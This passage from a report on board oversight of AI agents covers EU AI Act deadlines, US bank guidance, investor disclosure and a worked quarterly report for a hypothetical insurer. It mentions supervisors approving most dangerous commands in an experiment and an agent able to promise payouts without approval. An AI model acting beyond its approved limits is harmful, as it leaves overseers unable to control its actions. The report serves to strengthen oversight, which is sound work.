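Some deployers, including those that use AI to price life or health insurance, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

Companies had expected most of these duties to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July (Cooley) and moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include the deployers' duties.

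| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that fall under EU safety law |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the bans cover using such systems as well as selling them, so a company should check that no image tool available to its agents can be used this way.

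The extra time will be most useful for human oversight. A company can appoint a supervisor quickly, but Article 26 requires someone who is able to do the job, and it may take months of testing to find out whether they are. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers acting as supervisors approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands.

The duties fall on the company, not on its directors personally, but they could still affect directors' liability in Delaware. Once the rules apply, a US company that uses a badly supervised agent to screen European job applicants may be breaking the law as well as taking a business risk. A board that knew and did nothing would be easier to sue.

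### US bank guidance leaves agents out

US banks have long had detailed guidance on model risk, the danger of making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The main bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a new version, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance does not cover agents. The reason given, as quoted in American Banker, is that "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving."

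A bank's statistical model for scoring loan applicants would therefore normally fall within the guidance, while an agent that read the score and wrote to the applicant would fall outside it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to the agent. Those expectations don't cover how to validate an agent that may take a different path each time, so each bank has to work that out for itself.

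Even for the models the guidance covers, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026). The regulators also announced plans to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow. In the meantime, a US bank's directors could borrow APRA's four expectations, which do not depend on how any particular model works.

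### What companies tell investors

Investors see little of a board's work on AI. A listed US company's proxy statement, which stockholders receive before they vote, usually describes the directors' experience and the risks each committee oversees. Zurn cited Boeing's proxy statements as evidence of the safety committee's expertise. Investors would learn from a similar statement about AI that a committee was responsible for overseeing it, but not whether the committee had ever rejected a proposal or stopped an agent.

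Boeing's stockholders learned far more by using a Delaware law that lets stockholders inspect certain company records before suing. The law firm Akerman observes that a company's records can protect or expose it in lawsuits over what it told investors. For directors who had promised close oversight, minutes would help if they recorded a real discussion of an agent's failures, but not if they showed only a vendor's slides and no questions from the board.

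Under US securities law, a company can be liable for a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it omits, even though it does not have to disclose everything about its AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let part of a suit against CVS Health proceed on the basis of alleged half-truths. Investors allege that the company misrepresented the effects of its AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The judge has not decided whether the allegation is true.

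Promises about oversight can lead to lawsuits even when the oversight meets the legal standard. Boeing's directors defeated the Delaware claim, but a federal suit over the company's statements about safety survived a motion to dismiss and was still pending when Yim and colleagues wrote. In August, an appeals court ruled that the investors in that suit could not yet sue as a class because their method of calculating damages was too speculative.

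The insurer would also have to be careful about what it tells investors. Saying that a person approves every payment its agents make could be true and still mislead them if the Letter agent can promise a claimant $40,000 without anyone's approval.

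## What should a board report on AI agents contain?

Directors need useful information about the company's main risks to meet their legal duty, but few think they get it about AI. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that only 18 percent of directors give a rating of good or excellent to the metrics they receive linking AI's outcomes, risks and business performance. Advisory firms, law firms and directors' institutes have published a lot of advice on what a board should ask for. Most of it consists of principles and questions, so each company still has to turn it into a report that directors can act on.

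### What the published guidance recommends

The main guides agree that directors should know where the company uses AI and who is responsible for it, decide how much risk to accept, and hear about serious problems early, while managers run the systems. The guides differ mostly in how much they cover agents and how measurable their recommendations are.

KPMG's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), written with the business school INSEAD, covers AI in general. Its five principles concern strategy, technology and security, the workforce, trustworthy AI and the board's own work. It recommends that managers report where and why the company is adopting AI, and whether they see each use as a risk, an opportunity or both. *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), from KPMG's US arm, is specifically about agents. It treats them as holding delegated authority, and calls for managers to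 demonstrate that they can override agents and shut them down in practice. It ends with 13 questions for boards. *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, from the UK's Institute of Directors, also presents its guidance as questions.

*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm MinterEllison, comes closer to proposing rules that software could enforce. Boards would set "bright lines", actions that no agent may take alone, such as irreversible transactions above a set amount. Managers would classify each agent by its function, predictability, operating environment, scope and autonomy, and reassess it when any of these changed materially. Someone without specialised technical knowledge should be able to stop an agent immediately, and the company should test this as it tests its other emergency plans.

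PwC has the fullest list of measures, including the share of AI uses that the company has sorted by risk, the share of high-risk systems that pass testing, and the number of significant incidents that reach senior leaders. PwC warns boards not to rely only on measures of activity, such as the number of users, though its own list includes the percentage of employees who use approved AI tools every day. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), adds the number of unsanctioned tools that audits find and the share of AI spending that goes to the three largest vendors. It also gives one of the few numerical thresholds in any of these guides, but the threshold is for the share of pilot projects that reach production (15 to 25 percent), not for safety.

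The Australian Institute of Company Directors leaves the choice of indicators to each board and its managers. Its *Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) suggests that a board might accept different levels of risk for tools that staff use and tools that customers use, and asks for reports without unnecessary technical language. Tobias, in *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*, wants a one-page map of every agent, with its owner, permissions and guardrails, though a company with 400 agents could fit only the most dangerous ones on the page.

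None of the guides presents a test of whether boards that follow it oversee AI better. KPMG and INSEAD based their principles on interviews and discussions with experienced directors, so the principles reflect what directors worry about, which may differ from what works. The nearest thing to evidence on outcomes is a survey of 772 directors and executives, reported in the consultancy Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). In the survey, 63 percent of organisations with high returns on AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13 percent of those with low returns. But respondents judged their own returns, and companies whose AI projects succeed may have more to discuss. High returns also would not show that the agents were safe.

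Most of the publishers also sell advice, legal services or training to boards, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of what they recommend is still sensible.

A little practical evidence suggests that shorter documents work better. The software company Atlassian has its teams complete a review form before they deploy AI. According to AICD's case study, Atlassian found that staff were more likely to complete a shorter, simpler version accurately and needed less help with it. Directors who receive hundreds of pages before a meeting probably have similar difficulties.

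### From decisions to measures

A board makes four main decisions about agents: how much risk to accept, what agents may do, how much to spend on them and when they must stop. A figure belongs in the report only if it could change one of these decisions or if directors need it to interpret another figure. For example, directors need the total number of agents mainly to interpret coverage, the share of all agents to which a control applies.

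| Decision | Measure | Definition | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to accept | Coverage | Agents with enforced rules ÷ all agents found | Control plane; internal audit's own scan |
| Risk to accept | Largest blast radius | The most other agents that any one agent could affect | Orchestration graph, including shared files |
| Permitted uses | Unguarded irreversible actions | Agents that can make changes nobody can undo, with neither an enforced limit nor a person's approval | Permissions in the company's login systems |
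| Permitted uses | Overdue reviews | Agents past their review date or never reviewed ÷ all agents found | Registry; internal audit's scan |
| Permitted uses | Overrides | Share of approval requests that people reject or change, and share of planted bad requests they catch | Approval server |
| Spending | Net benefit | Savings and income that the finance team can trace, minus all costs | Company accounts |
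| Spending | Supplier concentration | Largest share of critical agents that depend on one supplier without a tested substitute | Registry, contracts and test results |
| When to stop | Incidents and near misses | Harmful actions, and harmful actions that someone or something stopped in time, per million actions | Alerts, complaints and corrected payments |
| When to stop | Halt time | Time from the start of a fault to the agent's last action, in a drill | Mail gateway or bank records |

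Each measure also needs a threshold and a response. The board should agree on both before it sees the figures, because managers who have just missed a threshold can usually find a reason to move it.

A board can set a threshold by starting from the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose the Letter agent sends its 300 emails over an hour, or five a minute, and a fault makes each one offer the claimant $2,000 too much. If the board will accept a loss of up to $150,000 from one such failure, the agent can send at most 75 wrong emails, so the insurer has 15 minutes to notice the fault and stop it. If 15 minutes is unrealistic, the board could instead limit the loss by having Letter send its emails more slowly.

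Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards may need updates every month, or even every two weeks, because AI changes too fast for a quarterly schedule. That could give directors more reports than they can read carefully. A quarterly report may be enough if managers must also tell the chair of the risk committee within a day when an agent causes serious harm or crosses a bright line.

### One quarter at the insurer

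Suppose the insurer now has far more than its five claims agents. Managers know of 400 agents, 320 of which have enforced rules, so they put coverage at 80 percent in their draft report. Internal audit then runs its own scan and finds 460. None of the additional 60 has enforced rules, so coverage is 320 ÷ 460, or about 70 percent. Even that is a maximum, since the scan may have missed some agents.

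Many boards would never have seen the lower figure. In NACD's 2025 survey of 211 respondents, only 21 percent said their boards had audited where the company was using AI.

The rest of the quarter's report might look like this. The thresholds are illustrations, and no published evidence supports these particular numbers.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 90% | 70% | Launch no new agents until coverage reaches 90%; cut off any agent that nobody claims within ten days |
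| Largest blast radius | 25 agents | 41 agents | Restrict the connections, or ask the board to accept the risk |
| Unguarded irreversible actions | No agents | 9 of the 46 agents able to make irreversible changes | Remove those permissions the same day |
| Overdue reviews | 5% | 24% (112 of 460) | Make agents read-only once they are 30 days overdue |
| Overrides | Reviewers catch at least 80% of planted requests | 70% caught (140 of 200); 2% of all requests overridden | Reduce the number of requests or add reviewers, then test again within a month |
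| Net benefit | Above zero | A loss of $0.2 million | Approve no more money until finance confirms a gain |
| Supplier concentration | 60% | 78% | Test a substitute within three months |
| Incidents | 2.5 per million actions | 2 per million (4 incidents); 31 near misses | None |
| Halt time | 15 minutes | 48 minutes | Let Letter run only under supervision until a drill meets the threshold |

The insurer has missed eight of its nine thresholds and cannot fix everything at once. It should start with the nine unguarded agents, because they can do irreversible harm. Eight of them are among the 60 agents that managers did not know about, so the original draft left them out.

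The report next gives the halt time. In the drill, staff took 47 minutes to notice the fault and decide to act, and the system then stopped Letter in under a minute. At five emails a minute, Letter would have sent about 240 wrong letters and cost the insurer $480,000, more than three times the loss the board had agreed to accept. A faster kill switch would make almost no difference, but the insurer could use software to compare each amount with the claims system and stop Letter after the second mismatch.

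The scan also raises the share of agents overdue for review. Managers reported that 52 of the 400 agents they knew about, or 13 percent, were overdue. The scan found 60 more that nobody had ever reviewed, which brings the total to 112 of 460, or about 24 percent.

The agent with a blast radius of 41 updates customers' addresses in a file that many other agents read. The board shouldn't treat this number as a measure of harm, because an agent that can affect only three others may be more dangerous if one of them makes payments. The report should therefore name the most serious thing each agent can affect.

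The insurer measures supplier concentration by counting the critical agents that depend on each supplier. It does this because an address-checking service might take 1 percent of the budget and still stop most claims work if it failed. The NACD measure, the share of spending that goes to the three largest vendors, would miss that risk, though it is easy to obtain from invoices and useful in price negotiations.

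The loss of $0.2 million depends on what counts as a benefit:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Models and computing | $400,000 |
| Licences and control plane | $250,000 |
| People who review the agents' work | $300,000 |
| Corrections and compensation | $150,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$1,100,000** |
| Benefit estimated by the claims department | $1,500,000 |
| Benefit that finance can trace | $900,000 |

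The claims department multiplied the hours saved by the average wage to estimate a net gain of $400,000. Finance counted only lower overtime and fewer contractors. The other hours saved may still have value if staff used them to help claimants, so the report should show both estimates. The freeze on new agents costs the insurer less than managers might claim, because it is not yet clear that the existing agents save money.

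### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the insurer's registered agents took two million recorded actions in the quarter. Internal audit checks a random sample of 10,000 actions and finds no violations of company rules. Managers want to tell the board that the agents are fully compliant.

A sample of 10,000 actions with no violations does not show that all two million actions were free of them. By the 3 ÷ n rule for clean audits, the auditors can be 95 percent confident only that the violation rate is below 0.03 percent, which allows for anywhere from zero to 600 violations in the two million actions. At a rate of 0.03 percent, a sample of 10,000 would still contain no violations about 5 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

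If the auditors miss half the violations in the actions they check, the limit doubles to 1,200. Even if they miss none, lowering the limit from 600 to 60 would require checking 100,000 actions, which would take more than 3,300 hours at two minutes each.

They can do better by choosing which actions to check. If 0.8 percent of the insurer's actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents, there are 16,000 irreversible actions, and a random sample of all actions will contain only about 80 of them.

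| What auditors check without finding a violation | Violations that could remain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 of all 2,000,000 actions | Up to 600 of any kind |
| The 80 or so irreversible actions in that sample | Almost 600 irreversible ones |
| 3,000 chosen at random from the 16,000 irreversible actions | About 16 irreversible ones |

Checking a separate sample of 3,000 irreversible actions takes less than a third of the work and gives the board far more information about the actions that should worry it most. This leaves the other actions unchecked, so the auditors might add a smaller sample of those.

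A sample of recorded actions can't cover the 60 agents the scan just found, because they left no records in the control plane, having never been connected to it. An accurate statement to the board would be: "We found no violations in 10,000 sampled actions by registered agents, which means there were probably fewer than 600 in two million." This is less comforting than "fully compliant", but directors can compare it with the risk they agreed to accept.

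### How a report can mislead

Several of the published measures are counts, which mean little without a denominator. The insurer's incidents rose from three in the previous quarter to four in this one, but its agents' actions rose from 1.5 million to two million, so the rate stayed at two per million. NACD's count of unsanctioned tools has a similar problem, since a company that looks harder will find more. The report should give the number of systems or departments searched beside the number of tools found.

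Even a rate can fluctuate by chance when incidents are rare. If the insurer's true rate stays at two per million, the observed rate will still exceed the threshold of 2.5 in roughly one quarter in five. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger an investigation before anyone shuts down part of the fleet.

Averages can hide one dangerous agent. Suppose an agent that closes customers' accounts takes 200 actions in the quarter, and every one is wrong. Those 200 errors are 0.01 percent of the fleet's two million actions, so the fleet could still appear 99.99 percent correct. The audit of 10,000 actions would include one of the 200 on average, and would have a 37 percent chance of including none. The insurer can avoid missing such an agent by checking a minimum number of actions from every agent that can do irreversible harm, and naming the worst performers in the report.

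Targets can also distort reporting. If managers' bonuses depend on having few incidents, the easiest way to improve the figure is to report fewer. PwC's suggested measure of how many incident problems a company fixes on time has the same weakness, because a team can improve it by classifying a difficult problem as minor. The insurer should set no target for near misses, since a report of one often means that a control worked and someone was willing to mention it. It should examine a sudden fall in these reports as closely as a sudden rise.

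The board can also compare reported incidents with evidence that the reporting team does not control. This quarter, internal audit reads customers' complaints and the list of corrected payments, and finds two incidents missing from the managers' count. The total rises from four to six, or three per million, which breaches the only threshold the insurer had appeared to meet.

### Who should produce the figures?

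In the insurer's draft, every misleading figure came from the people whose work it described. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen dictate the terms of oversight. This can happen without dishonesty. The managers who reported 80 percent coverage correctly divided 320 by the number of agents they knew about.

A vendor has more to gain from a good result. If a vendor reports that its control plane blocked 99 percent of forbidden actions, the board should ask who decided which actions were forbidden and whether the figure includes actions that never reached the control plane. The insurer could test this itself by having an agent attempt 100 forbidden actions by various routes.

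Managers still have to produce most of the report, because they understand the operations and have to act on the results. But internal audit should be able to check any figure without asking them for the data. That requires:

- permission to read the control plane's records, the approval logs, and the bank and mail records, but not to change them
- its own discovery scan, with a method that the teams being audited cannot alter
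- the right to send its findings to the board's audit committee unedited, with managers' replies alongside
- regular meetings with that committee when no managers are present

Access is of little use to auditors who lack the skills to assess agents, and APRA's review found that many did. AICD suggests outside assurance for expertise and objectivity but warns against relying too heavily on external experts. KPMG and PwC also recommend independent checks for some higher-risk systems, though both firms sell assurance services. A sensible compromise would be for the insurer to hire specialists for the first few audits and require them to train its own staff.

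Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI is starting to narrow the gap between what executives and boards know. According to AICD, the Australian telecoms company Telstra has built an agent that helps its directors analyse their board papers. Such a tool might flag that coverage is 80 percent on one page and 70 percent on another. But if it reads only the papers that managers supply, it cannot detect 60 agents that those papers leave out.

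PwC also suggests that directors ask managers to describe the most significant issue they have dealt with since the last meeting and how they resolved it. If managers of a fleet that takes two million actions a quarter cannot think of one, the board has reason to doubt that problems are reaching the managers.

### Does the board need an AI committee?

The guides seem to disagree more than they do because they use the word "committee" for two different things. A board committee is made up of directors and oversees managers, while a management committee is made up of executives and specialists who approve uses of AI and run the controls. The dedicated AI risk committee that Evans and colleagues recommend appears to be a management committee.

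According to AICD's case study, Commonwealth Bank of Australia's board oversees AI through its existing risk committees, while a separate AI Risk Committee advises on higher-risk uses and challenges them. Telstra also has a specialist management body, but had to redesign it after concerns that its work overlapped with existing functions and that its processes would not scale. The new council deals only with risks specific to AI and leaves privacy and cyber security to the teams that already handle them.

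Opinions differ more on whether a board should have a dedicated committee. Corporate Board Member's *As Gen AI Enters The Boardroom, Five Director Must-Dos For 2026* recommends that boards consider a technology or innovation committee. Its members would have time to follow a technical subject between meetings. A board whose audit committee already spends most of its time on the accounts may have no other way to give agents enough attention.

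PwC prefers that the full board handle AI strategy in most companies and that existing committees divide the other AI work, because AI affects finance, staffing and compliance as well as technology. It reports that only 17 percent of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15 percent in 2021. AICD considers dedicated AI bodies unnecessary for some organisations, and KPMG's principles don't prescribe a structure. The main danger of a separate committee is that the other directors may stop asking questions. An agent that underpays claimants could then go unnoticed, because the technology committee checks that the software works and the risk committee assumes that someone else is watching the agent.

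The insurer probably doesn't need a new committee. The full board can set the limits and bright lines, the risk committee can review the quarterly report, and the audit committee can receive internal audit's findings directly. This division keeps the people who check the figures separate from those who act on them. If the risk committee repeatedly runs out of time for the report, the board should reconsider whether to create a new committee.

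### Does it need a specialist director?

In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71 percent of about 600 directors of US public companies said their boards needed to strengthen their AI skills. Boards surveyed by the accounting firm BDO expected their most significant challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies (Jaeger, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, 2026).

Boards have been slow to recruit for these skills. Only 27 percent of the directors in PwC's survey rated specialist expertise, such as AI or cyber security, as very important in a new director, while 81 percent said the same of fit with the board's culture. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025. Some directors may have expertise that their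 companies don't disclose, and others may be listed as having it after only a short course. NACD's guide sensibly asks boards to verify such credentials.

The case for a specialist is that someone on the board has to recognise a weak answer. A director who has run large software systems might ask how the insurer counted its agents, or whether the halt drill included the time it took to notice the fault. A board that chooses new members mainly for cultural fit may also get fewer people willing to ask such questions.

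Sandlin and colleagues object that a board cannot rely on the expertise of one director. The other directors may defer to that specialist even on how much risk to accept, where the specialist has no special authority. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and someone who built AI systems five years ago may never have worked with agents.

Training the whole board avoids these problems, but if managers do most of the teaching, directors learn about agents from the people they are supposed to challenge. Deloitte found that organisations more commonly build their boards' AI capability through management briefings and director education than through recruitment. Westpac, another Australian bank, gives its board and executives a joint series of lessons on culture, responsible AI and the technology itself. This gives both groups a common vocabulary, though outside teachers would make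 the board more independent.

A specialist would be most valuable at a company whose main business depends on its agents. For the insurer, an outside adviser who attends the risk committee twice a year may be enough, provided the directors choose the adviser themselves. The most important correction in the insurer's quarterly report required no technical expertise, because any director could have asked whether anyone had looked for agents missing from the list.
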